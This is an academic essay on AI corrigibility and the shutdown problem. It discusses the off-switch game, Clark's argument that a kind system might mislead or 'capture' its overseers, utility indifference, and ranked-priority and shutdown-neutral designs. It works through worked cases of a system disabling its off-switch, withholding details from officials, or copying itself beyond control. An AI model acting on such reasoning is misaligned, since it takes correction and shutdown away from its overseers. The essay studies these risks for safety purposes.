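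He finds support in the work of Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children. She thinks that removing every opportunity for parents to misuse their power with impunity would sacrifice something more important, which is children's interest in adequate care, including intimacy. But she thinks parents should still keep to the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" they can.

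Luck uses the family only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself. Even so, the comparison makes a superior system's power over us seem more acceptable than it is. Children grow up, and a court can remove a child from a cruel parent, but nobody could remove humanity from the system's care. Gheaus's principle may even count against Luck's conclusion. If the officials could get the same benefits from a system that had no route to the relay, they should choose that system because the arrangement would be less dominating.

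Luck doesn't discuss off-switches, but his second future depends on an off-switch failing. When the AI blocks the attack, humanity's obvious response is to switch it off. If the switch works, the attack goes ahead. The AI can prevent the atrocity only if it is able and willing to disable the switch, so an enforceable control would be a defect in Luck's ideal system.

A republican doesn't have to want the atrocity to succeed. Pettit objects to power that people don't control, and a police force under proper control can stop a murderer without dominating anyone. But in Luck's example all of humanity is corrupt, so human control of the AI would not help. The example is good evidence that domination can be better than a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that the officials should want a system that sometimes overrules them.

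Suppose the officials try to shut their system down 100 times and are right to do so 95 times. The system disables the panel whenever it judges a shutdown to be wrong, and it judges correctly nine times in ten. On average it would block 4.5 of the five mistaken shutdowns, but also 9.5 of the justified ones, so about two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. If it judged correctly 99 times in 100, about a sixth of its refusals would still be mistakes. Its errors are also unlikely to be random. If its values or information are wrong, it may be most certain that it should refuse in the very cases the officials built the panel for. To rely on its permission, the officials would have to know beforehand that its judgement was better than theirs, and then they would hardly need a panel.

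### Why a kind system might still work around its switch

Kramer's recluse is harmless because he wants nothing from his neighbours, but a kind system wants things to go well for people and might think a shutdown would hurt them. In *The Veto Variable*, an August preprint, Clark (2026) argues that a system's concern for human welfare protects people much better than it protects their ability to shut it down.

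A system that aims for people to flourish can't succeed by destroying them, but it can often do more for them if nobody switches it off. People who hold switches sometimes use them for reasons that have little to do with anyone's welfare, such as legal liability, competition or political pressure. A system convinced that it does good will expect such shutdowns to leave people worse off, so it has a reason to make shutdowns less likely, and it can do this without hurting anyone. It might leave a worrying detail out of a briefing, or arrange the calendar so that two officials seldom meet. These are examples of capture, which means making switch-holders less likely to use a control by degrading their information, options or coordination rather than by earning their trust.

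Clark argues that a kind system might still manipulate the officials, even though manipulation is bad for them, because that harm would barely count towards a goal that adds up everyone's welfare.

Let ρ be the number of switch-holders divided by the number of people whose welfare the system counts. Let μ be the share of her own welfare that an official loses when the system manipulates her. On the theories Clark has in mind, μ can't be more than 1, because she can't lose more than all of it. If everyone has the same level of welfare, capturing all the officials reduces the total by a fraction μρ. Let *N* be the net gain from capture, as a fraction of the most that the goal could achieve if nobody ever used the switch. Clark also assumes that this maximum equals the population's total welfare, so that the gain and the loss are in the same units. The goal then deters capture only if

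*N* ≤ μρ.

Since μ is at most 1, this requires ρ to be at least *N*. In other words, the share of the population that holds the switch must be at least as large as the share of the goal that capture would recover.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the officials' system serves three million people and provides 5 per cent of their total welfare. It expects a 20 per cent chance of a shutdown, which is an expected loss of 1 per cent of the total. A quiet campaign to mislead the officials has a 50 per cent chance of recovering 0.6 points of that loss, an expected gain of 0.3 points. From this the system subtracts 0.05 for the effort and 0.02 because misled officials do their jobs less well. It subtracts another 0.08 for the 2 per cent chance that the officials notice and shut it down, which would add 4 points to the expected loss. The expected net gain is 0.15 per cent of total welfare.

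Three officials among three million people are one in a million, or 0.0001 per cent. The gain from the campaign is 1,500 times the greatest harm to the officials that the system's goal could count. At least 4,500 people would have to hold the switch for the harm to outweigh the gain. But if the chance of detection were 10 per cent rather than 2, the campaign would lose more than it gained, and the system would leave the officials alone however little it valued their independence.

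Clark gives no figure for *N*, because every quantity behind it would be a guess, but he does give a ratio, which he labels a stipulation. If 20,000 people at the leading laboratories and their regulators hold the switch on behalf of 8.1 billion, ρ is about 2.5 in a million. To deter capture that recovers a thousandth of the goal, 400 times as many people would have to hold the switch. In his other example, a jurisdiction of 10,000 people has 200 overseers drawn from its own members, so ρ is 0.02. If the system counts only its users' welfare and none of the overseers are users, ρ is zero and harm to the overseers doesn't count.

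### Where Clark's argument fails

The result depends on three conditions. The system must add up levels of welfare and give everyone equal weight. Capture must harm only the people captured. The system must also be what Clark calls settled, meaning that it expects nothing useful from being corrected, neither information about its goal nor help in catching its mistakes.

The first condition fails under several theories of welfare and justice. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are badly off, and a maximin theory judges a situation by its worst-off member, so under either theory, harm to a single official might count heavily however large the population is. A theory that treats autonomy as a constraint, rather than as one good among others, forbids manipulating even one official. A goal that counts only improvements in welfare also changes the comparison, because the system must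 weigh the officials' whole welfare against the smaller sum it could add.

On other theories, the second condition fails because capture harms everybody. Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities that make up a good life includes control over one's environment. If the system has secretly captured the officials, all three million people have lost some of that control. Capture also harms everyone if freedom from domination is part of welfare, or if people prefer overseers whom nobody has manipulated. The total loss then grows with the population, even though there are only three officials. A campaign that misleads the whole public rather than just the officials does a lot of harm for a similar reason.

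Clark's result holds on James Griffin's account, where welfare depends on desires that others haven't manipulated, as long as the campaign affects only the officials. It is even stronger on a theory that counts only pleasant experience, since an official who never learns of the campaign may feel no worse. Clark admits that this leaves out every developed philosophical theory on which the autonomy of the governed matters. He thinks the remaining cases are important because developers tend to train systems on the aspects of welfare they can measure, and people's control over their own affairs is hard to measure. This claim about training is plausible, but his inequality doesn't prove it.

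Capture also can't recover more welfare than the system provides, so a system that only runs a museum's lights would preserve little by misleading the curators. Clark is worried about systems that a large population depends on heavily. For these, a bigger group of switch-holders may not be enough either, because a system that copied itself to other servers would make their switches useless without manipulating anyone, and would therefore avoid the downside of manipulation that Clark calculates.

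Clark presents no evidence that any existing system makes this calculation, and he says nobody yet knows whether capture would be worthwhile. His argument still weakens the case for relying on kindness, because it identifies a motive for a kind system to interfere with its switch. The officials can't infer from the system's concern for their welfare that the probability of interference is 0.001 rather than 0.2. The argument applies less to Luck's ideal dominator, which values people's freedom and so would count capture as a real harm. But that kindness requires more than wanting people to be healthy and content, and engineers would have to build it in deliberately.

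The third condition may be the easiest to break in practice. A system that expects the officials to catch some of its mistakes would lose those corrections if it captured the officials. This loss doesn't shrink as the population grows, so in principle three officials could be enough to deter the system. Clark accepts that a system would have a reason to keep its off-switch working if it had well-founded doubts about its goal and correctly saw people as the source of that goal.

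## Deference that lasts while the system is unsure: the off-switch game

A system that doubts whether it has understood what people want can learn something when they reach for its off-switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea. A machine ordinarily does worse at its task if somebody switches it off halfway, which gives it an incentive to avoid being switched off. Co-author Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wants designers to build machines that are unsure of their objectives, expresses this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The model shows how doubt about the task can reverse that incentive.

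### Three moves

The game has one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot's sole aim is to do what is best for the human. It moves first and has three choices:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*. Disabling the off-switch is one way of doing this.
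2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can tell the human what it proposes and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The robot can always bypass the human, so her control works only while the robot permits it. In the game, this is a given, and the question is when the robot would choose to wait for her.

### What waiting is worth

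A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Waiting for her therefore yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, and the robot's expected result is E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Without her, the robot has to choose on the basis of the average alone. It acts if E[*U*] is positive and switches itself off otherwise, which yields max(E[*U*], 0). The advantage of waiting is the difference:

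Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Δ is never negative. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. If the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, Δ is greater than zero. When the action looks good on balance, Δ equals the average harm the human would prevent. This result is a case of a theorem in decision theory that free and reliable information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average.

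This works only if the human's choice depends on *U*. Suppose lightning sometimes cuts the robot's power, whatever the robot is doing. Waiting to see whether lightning strikes never beats the better of the other two moves, because a strike gives the robot no information about the action. So the robot needs to treat a human's decision to switch it off as evidence that it has made a mistake.

### When the officials make mistakes

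The following figures are invented. Suppose the three officials' system plans to move some hospital records to a new network. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the move being worth +10 and 0.3 to it being worth −20. Acting at once yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the officials never make a mistake, waiting for them yields an average of 7, because they allow the move if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

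Now suppose the officials make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the move is good or bad. They let a good move through with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting then yields 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, or 7 − 13*e*. The system does better by waiting only while this is more than 1, which means while *e* is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent.

The limit falls quickly as the system becomes more confident that the move is good.

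| System's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting for perfect officials | Error rate at which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | about 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |

In this model, the system defers to officials exactly when an order to stop would change its decision. If officials are wrong one time in twenty, the system would stop deferring once its confidence that a move is good passed about 97.4 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, it would calculate that a move they tried to stop still had an 84 per cent chance of being good.

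Requiring two keys out of three also makes honest mistakes rarer, if the officials err independently. A system that is 99 per cent confident would then wait for officials who are each wrong up to about 8.4 per cent of the time. With a single official, the limit is 2 per cent.

In the game, whether the system keeps permitting shutdown depends on how sure it is of its plan and how often it thinks the officials are wrong. The officials cannot directly control either belief. The system might become surer of its plan as it learns, or it might lower its opinion of the officials after they stop something harmless. Either change could lead it to withdraw permission, even if the relay and the keys are untouched and the system is as kind as before. If the officials err 5 per cent of the time but the system thinks they err 15 per cent of the time, it will act on the higher figure.

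Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are open about this. Their own example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch. They also replace the constant error rate with a more realistic one, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

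Δ = σ²*s* − |μ|*c*.

Here *s* measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking someone who can tell good actions from bad. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain and faces an irrational human has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is hardly useful.

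### Obedience to good orders

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but the officials' system works for them for years and learns from each order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell (2017) studied a robot that hears an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot doesn't know the human's preferences at the start and has to infer them from her orders.

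A robot that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the best possible estimate of the human's preferences does at least as well, on average, in every round as one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake. As its estimate improves, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when the order is the best available action. The robot eventually gains most from acting independently when the human is least rational, although her errors also slow its learning of what she wants.

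By that stage the orders have no effect. If the officials' system had learned their preferences perfectly, it would stop whenever stopping was best. An observer would see it obey each time, although it would have stopped without the order. The officials would get what they wanted from the panel, but the panel would have become one of Sterz and colleagues' pseudo-options.

Things go worse if the robot is wrong about what people can care about. Suppose the officials value patients' privacy, but the system's model of their preferences leaves it out. If they stop a transfer to protect privacy, the system can explain the order only as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot whose model lacked features that mattered to the human disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features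 erred towards obedience but still did better than the one that simply obeyed. The researchers therefore suggest giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also tested a precaution in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks how often its own model would have led it to do the same. If the two disagree too often, the robot treats its model as faulty and keeps obeying. This did better than plain learning when the model was missing features, and no worse otherwise. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience until their models are better. Applied to shutdown controls, the first part of this advice is an argument for eventually giving them up.

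### When the system knows things the officials don't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each side have private information. Even when the human is perfectly rational and both sides have the same goal, the system sometimes does best by acting without waiting for the human's decision.

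In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI has code that works on only one of the two versions, and it knows which, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
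| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person must decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. On version 1.0, running the code yields −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it yields +2 on average, so she agrees. Together they get +1 on average. They do better if the AI runs the old code at once and waits only when it has the new code. She can then infer from the request that the code is new, so she refuses it on version 1.0 and accepts it on version 2.0. This raises the average to 7/4, and no other plan does as well.

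The owner of a version 2.0 computer loses 1 when the AI has the old code. She would have stopped the AI if she had known, but she never gets the chance. Her switch therefore fails the standard that a control works only if the system stops whenever its informed holders would want it to. It fails because the AI was pursuing her interests as well as it could.

Garber and colleagues also prove two results about extreme cases. If the human knows everything that the AI knows, the AI can always wait without loss. If the AI knows everything that the human knows, including what she wants, it never needs to wait. A superior system that relies on prediction is close to the second case. If it can tell exactly what the officials know and want, it would learn nothing from their answer, so in the game it would have no positive reason to keep the panel working. If the officials never erred, it would have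 no reason to disable the panel either, but even a small loss from waiting would give it one.

Better-informed officials can get less deference. In a variation on the file example, Garber and colleagues let the person see her computer's full version number instead of only the first digit. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but the AI waits in fewer cases. Giving the AI more ways to communicate can also reduce deference. In some games they construct, adding one message to the AI's options changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Deference is restored if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, although that assumes a human could take it all in.

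Another of their results is directly relevant to capture. If the human infers nothing from the fact that the AI has asked her, better information can lead her to worse decisions, and an AI that could choose what she sees might do better by showing her less. Clark described a benevolent system that had a motive to keep officials poorly informed because their welfare hardly counted in the total. Here the AI has that motive even though it wants exactly what the human wants.

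These examples prove that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues don't know how often they arise elsewhere. They also point out that the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about. For example, if the officials value being asked for its own sake, a plan that gets the files deleted more often may still be the wrong one.

### Other ways to learn the answer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out an important limitation of their model. The robot's only source of information about the objective is the human at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide by itself.

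In the hospital records example, a single test may be enough to remove the system's reason to defer. Suppose the system is 70 per cent confident, as at first, and can run a test that reveals whether the move is good but lowers its payoff by 0.5. If it disables the panel, runs the test and acts only on a good result, it gets 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. If it instead waits for officials who err 10 per cent of the time, it gets 5.7. Waiting is better only if the officials err less than 3.8 per cent of the time. If the system runs the test and leaves the panel alone, it ends up certain of the answer, so a mistaken official can only make the result worse.

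The officials are like advisers whose client keeps them on as long as their advice is worth paying for. An adviser with unique knowledge has some power over a client, even a much stronger one. The officials' position would be fairly secure if only they could know what they wanted, but people's wishes also show in their letters, purchases, votes and complaints, and a system with access to all of these can learn what the officials want without relying on their advice.

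### Signals, costs and repeated play

Later versions of the game model how the robot learns what the human wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the human send the robot a list of her preferences, from which it estimates her utility. In their running example, she says which of several amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. They prove that when her judgement is imperfect, deferring can be the robot's best move only if the robot is uncertain about her utility, but this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that deferring is best.

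Penalising the robot for sending messages makes it less willing to wait for the human. A robot with no uncertainty then always bypasses her, even if she is perfectly rational, because asking her incurs the penalty and can't improve the decision. As a robot becomes more confident, it gains less by asking, so a smaller penalty is enough to make it bypass her. In the hospital example, a system with 70 per cent confidence gains 6 by waiting for perfect officials and would accept a long delay. At 99 per cent it gains only 0.2. Benavoli and colleagues recommend that people who value the off-switch not penalise the robot for communicating.

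In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 imperfect preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred to her, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did. So uncertainty has to be part of how the system makes decisions. A system trained to sound modest may still calculate with a single estimate.

Deference is harder to predict when there is more than one system. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, modelled two agents that can each act or ask for human supervision. In some cases where the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, one of them became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational, the reverse of what the simpler game predicts.

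In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let an AI agent and a human interact repeatedly. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. In one experiment, an agent that habitually cut across a grid met newly added lava on its route. The human could only replace a dangerous step with a randomly chosen safe one, and did not know where the agent was going. The agent still learned to ask near the lava, and reached its goal without entering it. In a second experiment, two language models played the agent and the human in tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock, and violations of safety rules fell.

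The experiments show that a much less capable helper can be worth asking, as long as it can recognise danger. The agent decides whether to ask, and the human cannot force it to. Overman and Bayati deliberately rule out any human override when the agent chooses to act, and state that "the agent must voluntarily subject itself to oversight". Their agents ask because the designers have set the rewards to favour asking.

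### Whether a system can stay uncertain

Russell's side has a reply to most of this. Benavoli and colleagues list three principles behind his approach: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should be uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. On this view, a system that is 99 per cent sure when the evidence supports 70 per cent is badly designed, and its failure to wait shows what is wrong with overconfidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that designers must represent a system's uncertainty accurately. They add that even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly might lack a fact that she has, and so do something she knows would be disastrous.

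The reply is better than the table's falling limits suggest, because deference depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If the system were 99 per cent confident but the remaining 1 per cent was an outcome worth −500 instead of −20, it would wait for officials who erred up to about 34 per cent of the time. A system that took catastrophic mistakes seriously could be very sure of itself and still have a strong reason to keep the panel working, and it would defer most on the actions that people most want to be able to stop.

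But a system whose uncertainty is accurate may not stay uncertain. It will often have good grounds for becoming more confident as it learns, and the second principle requires it to be uncertain only at first. Suppose it faces 1,000 moves like the original one and is 99 per cent confident, accurately, that each is good. Ten of the moves are harmful. Officials with a 5 per cent error rate would stop 9.5 of these on average, but they would also block 49.5 good ones. Under the game's payoffs, the system gets 9,700 by ignoring the officials and 9,395 by waiting for them, so even a perfectly designed system would bypass them all 1,000 times.

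Designers could prolong a system's deference by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding more uncertainty reduces this value more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. To keep its customers' off switch working, a developer would have to accept a less useful product and continue to accept it while competitors did not.

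The more serious difficulty is that a system can be uncertain about the wrong things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed a case with a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. In 10 per cent of cases, the robot has a misplaced sign that makes it calculate +54 instead of −50. This faulty robot is still unsure which preference the human has, but it believes the risky option is better either way, so nothing she says can change its choice. The fault and the dangerous preference coincide in 5 per cent of cases, which subtracts 2.5 from the average result. Since the most she can gain is 2, no policy of hers gives a positive average, even if she has an off-switch that the robot is free to ignore.

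If the designers instead hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. This works only while the robot can't avoid the situation in which the command takes effect, and Carey shows that a faulty robot will avoid it if it can.

Carey argues that people want a shutdown button for when their other assurances have failed, and a mistake in the system's model of human preferences is one of those failures. He calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Designers could rely on the theorems only if the system were uncertain about everything that could matter and had no errors in the approximations it uses to reason about that uncertainty. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that such systems obey only when their own inferences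 support obeying. Milli and colleagues have a good case that it is a feature when the system's model is right, but the officials built their panel partly because they can't be sure that it is.

The off-switch game therefore only partly answers Clark, whose argument applies only to a system that expects nothing useful from correction. He concedes that people disagree about how many systems would be like this, and that nobody has tested whether systems regard their own competence as settled. The officials would be more secure if their system's willingness to stop didn't depend on its confidence. Some designs, such as the one in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), aim for this by ranking obedience to shutdown above the system's task.

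## Deference built in as a fixed priority

Defenders of built-in deference think the three officials are in the same position as a banker opening a strongroom. The lock is far stronger than she is, but it opens when she turns the right key because a locksmith built it to. On their view, if people gave the system a lasting disposition to stop when two keys turn, its cooperation is part of the shutdown mechanism, like the relay, and not a favour to the officials.

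Defenders of this view can answer the republicans. Pettit came to define domination as exposure to power that the exposed person doesn't control. The system's aims determine how it uses its power, so people who have fixed those aims can claim to control that power. Defenders can also object to the counterfactual test for an enforceable control, which supposes that the system's aim changes so that it opposes shutdown. In their view, the fixed aim is what secures the control, so the test removes the safeguard it is supposed to assess.

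Fixed deference would also let the officials stop a system that is certain they are wrong, so they would keep the power to make bad decisions. Kindness and uncertainty do not guarantee them this power. A kind system stops only if it judges that stopping is best, and in the off-switch game a system that is sure enough of its plan overrules fallible officials. Fixed deference works only if engineers can build such a disposition, which has proved harder than it sounds.

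### Why a reward for stopping is not enough

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum conditions for a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, people's attempts to alter it or switch it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

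They then tried to write down a suitable goal for a system with a shutdown button. The obvious idea is to have the system value its ordinary task if nobody presses the button and value shutting down if somebody does, but it is hard to decide how much shutting down should be worth. Suppose that carrying on is worth 100 to the officials' system, and that there is an even chance they will turn their keys. If shutdown is worth 40, the system's expected value is 70. It could raise this to 89.5 by reassuring the officials, which would cut the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent but reduce the value of carrying on to 95. If shutdown is worth 150, its expected value is 125 if it does nothing, but 144.5 if it puts the same effort into alarming the officials until the chance of shutdown is 90 per cent. A system that values shutdown this highly might deliberately do harm to get itself switched off.

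Both temptations disappear if shutdown is worth exactly 100, but only until the system's prospects change. A technique called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong of Oxford proposed, keeps the two sides level by adding a correction to the value of shutdown:

correction = E[task value | no press] − E[shutdown value | press].

The system then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, and Soares and colleagues prove that it won't sacrifice any part of its task to change the odds of a press.

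Unfortunately, the system won't sacrifice anything to keep the shutdown button working either. Suppose it writes a helper program to move hospital records, and making the helper obey the button would take an extra second. The correction compensates the system for whatever goes wrong in a shutdown, so it loses nothing if the helper can't be stopped, and it skips that step to save the second.

The correction also makes the system behave as if nobody will ever press the button, which has odd results. In one of the paper's examples, a system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the system expects 10. The coin's odds are the same as before, but the system has now arranged to be switched off whenever it lands tails.

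Penalties for deception don't solve the problem, because a system that would gain by misleading its programmers has a reason to look for ways to influence them that don't count as deception under the penalty. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted a system with no incentive to resist shutdown, and they concluded that no existing design met all their requirements.

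### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, offers a design to meet them in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He replaces the single goal with five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval;
2. keeping the off-switch usable;
3. saying only true things;
4. avoiding irreversible side effects;
5. doing the task.

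The system adds the scores together, but with weights that stop success at the task from making up for a failure to wait. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights and the task can't be worth more than *B* in either direction, one of the conditions is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅.

Suppose *B* is 10, the task has a weight of 1, and side effects and truthfulness have weights of 40 and 45. The weight on waiting must then be more than 45 + 20 + 10, or 75.

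For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy for such a system is to wait for approval, leave the switch as it was, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and then do the task as well as those limits allow. This holds no matter how sure the system is or how often people make mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital record transfers, the ranked system would wait for the officials every time and achieve 305 less than a system that ignored them. The officials accept this loss in exchange for a switch that doesn't depend on the system's opinion of them. They must also approve all 1,000 transfers, because this system never acts without asking.

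A finite weight is enough only because Nayebi caps the value of the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at the task could make up for evading it. The system values stopping only if the human has told it to stop, so it has no reason to provoke a shutdown. But Soares and colleagues warned that a system told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still stop.

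Nayebi's guarantee is much weaker over many decisions. He extends it to systems that act repeatedly, create other systems and have learned the five scores imperfectly, and he gives a limit on the probability of failure that depends on the size of their errors. But a system might break a rule today to keep the rules better later, for instance by deceiving an official now so that she doesn't approve something irreversible next month. Nayebi excludes this by assuming that the safety margin for each rule is larger than anything the system could gain in future rounds.

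That assumption is very demanding. Let γ be the value of the next round relative to this one. The margin for side effects is less than α₄, while the possible future gain is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), because each of the top four weights is at least α₄. The margin can exceed the gain only if γ is below 1/9, so the system must value each round less than a ninth as much as the one before. Even at γ = 0.1, the limit on the probability of failure over ten rounds contains a factor of about 1.1 billion, so the limit is informative only if the learned scores are almost perfect. Systems that plan months ahead fall outside the theorem, so although they might still defer, this proof gives the officials no reason to expect it.

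### Officials who ask when they need to

An obedient system is little use if nobody tells it to stop. Carey, who devised the robot with the misplaced sign, and Tom Everitt therefore added a condition on the human called vigilance, which Nayebi adopts. A vigilant human orders a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, stopping is better than going on. If the human is vigilant, the system is obedient, and switching it off isn't itself expected to do harm, then the system is guaranteed to do no harm on average. Obedience alone doesn't guarantee this. Nayebi proves that a corrigible system can do more harm than good, and that a beneficial one can ignore its switch.

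Vigilance in this form is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because an official who acts sensibly on what little she knows still counts as vigilant when the system has withheld information from her. Nayebi's truthfulness score, which penalises only false statements, doesn't prevent this. A system that omits a worrying detail from a briefing, or says nothing at all, gets a perfect score. The officials could then have an obedient system and a proof that it is beneficial on average, but the panel would fail whenever they would have turned their keys had they known more.

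People also have to stay vigilant, and no system design can do that for them. If the officials approve 1,000 transfers a day, they will probably start doing so out of habit, and the system will keep deferring to them even though they are no longer really considering each transfer.

### Not caring when shutdown comes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from the system's preferences about when it stops. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's central theorem, which concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. On fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. According to Benavoli and colleagues, Thornley also proved that an agent discriminating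 enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

His remedy is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between histories of the same length. It could compare two ways of spending the time before a five o'clock shutdown, but it wouldn't prefer a shutdown at six to one at five, or the reverse.

Suppose that this agent could do 4 units of work before a shutdown at five o'clock, or 10 before one at six. Distracting the officials would make the later shutdown more likely but use up one unit of work, leaving 3 or 9. The agent would then achieve 75 per cent of the best possible result for the shorter day, or 90 per cent for the longer one. If it left the officials alone, it could achieve 100 per cent for either. Because the agent judges itself by this percentage, it has no reason to distract them, however much later the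 shutdown would come.

An agent scored on this percentage has no reason to avoid a delay that doesn't lower its score. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents on this measure in gridworlds, small games in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. Some squares had a button that postponed the end of the game. The researchers also rewarded agents for being neutral about length, meaning equally likely to bring about each possible ending time. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures, so in a game with two possible lengths they would postpone the end about half the time. This training removes a motive for fighting the officials but doesn't teach obedience, so something else still has to make the system stop when they turn their keys.

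Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. If the short game offers one coin and the long one 1,000, an ordinary agent takes the 1,000, while a neutral agent gets 500.5 on average. He also doubts that neutrality is needed, because an agent can prefer one thing in general and another after a request. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. Similarly, an agent that wants to keep working might want to stop when asked, either because the request is evidence of danger or because it cares about respecting people's wishes. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, and Thornley thinks it would be hard to train agents to care. Tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of agents, measure how often current agents comply.

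Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose a more radical design, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. It would have strong reason to keep the officials' panel working. They also expect it to act as a tripwire, presumably because it would shut itself down once it could reach its own switch. The obvious danger, which Soares and colleagues identified, is that the system will manipulate or frighten people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem.

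### Whether the system can change its own disposition

Suppose one of these designs works, and the officials' system has deferred to them for years. Whether the officials currently have power over it depends on what could end its deference.

If the system can revise its disposition to defer, the officials again control shutdown only while the system permits it, even though people built the disposition in. Even without being hostile, the system might rewrite its aims or hand its work to a successor that doesn't defer. The system with utility indifference, for example, let its helper program escape the panel to save a second. Nayebi would hard-wire his five scores and copy them unchanged into every new system. He also proves that, once someone has modified a system, no general procedure can determine in every case whether it will ever break the rules. Such a procedure would solve the halting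 problem by deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which is known to be impossible. Inspectors can check a system's behaviour only over a limited number of steps.

The system might also be able to change the disposition but never do so. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that wants to keep its switch, and the switch's effect, even when it can modify itself. An agent judges a proposed change to its aims by the aims it already has, which is why, according to Soares and colleagues, a system with the wrong goals would resist correction. For the same reason, a system whose first priority is to defer would resist losing that priority.

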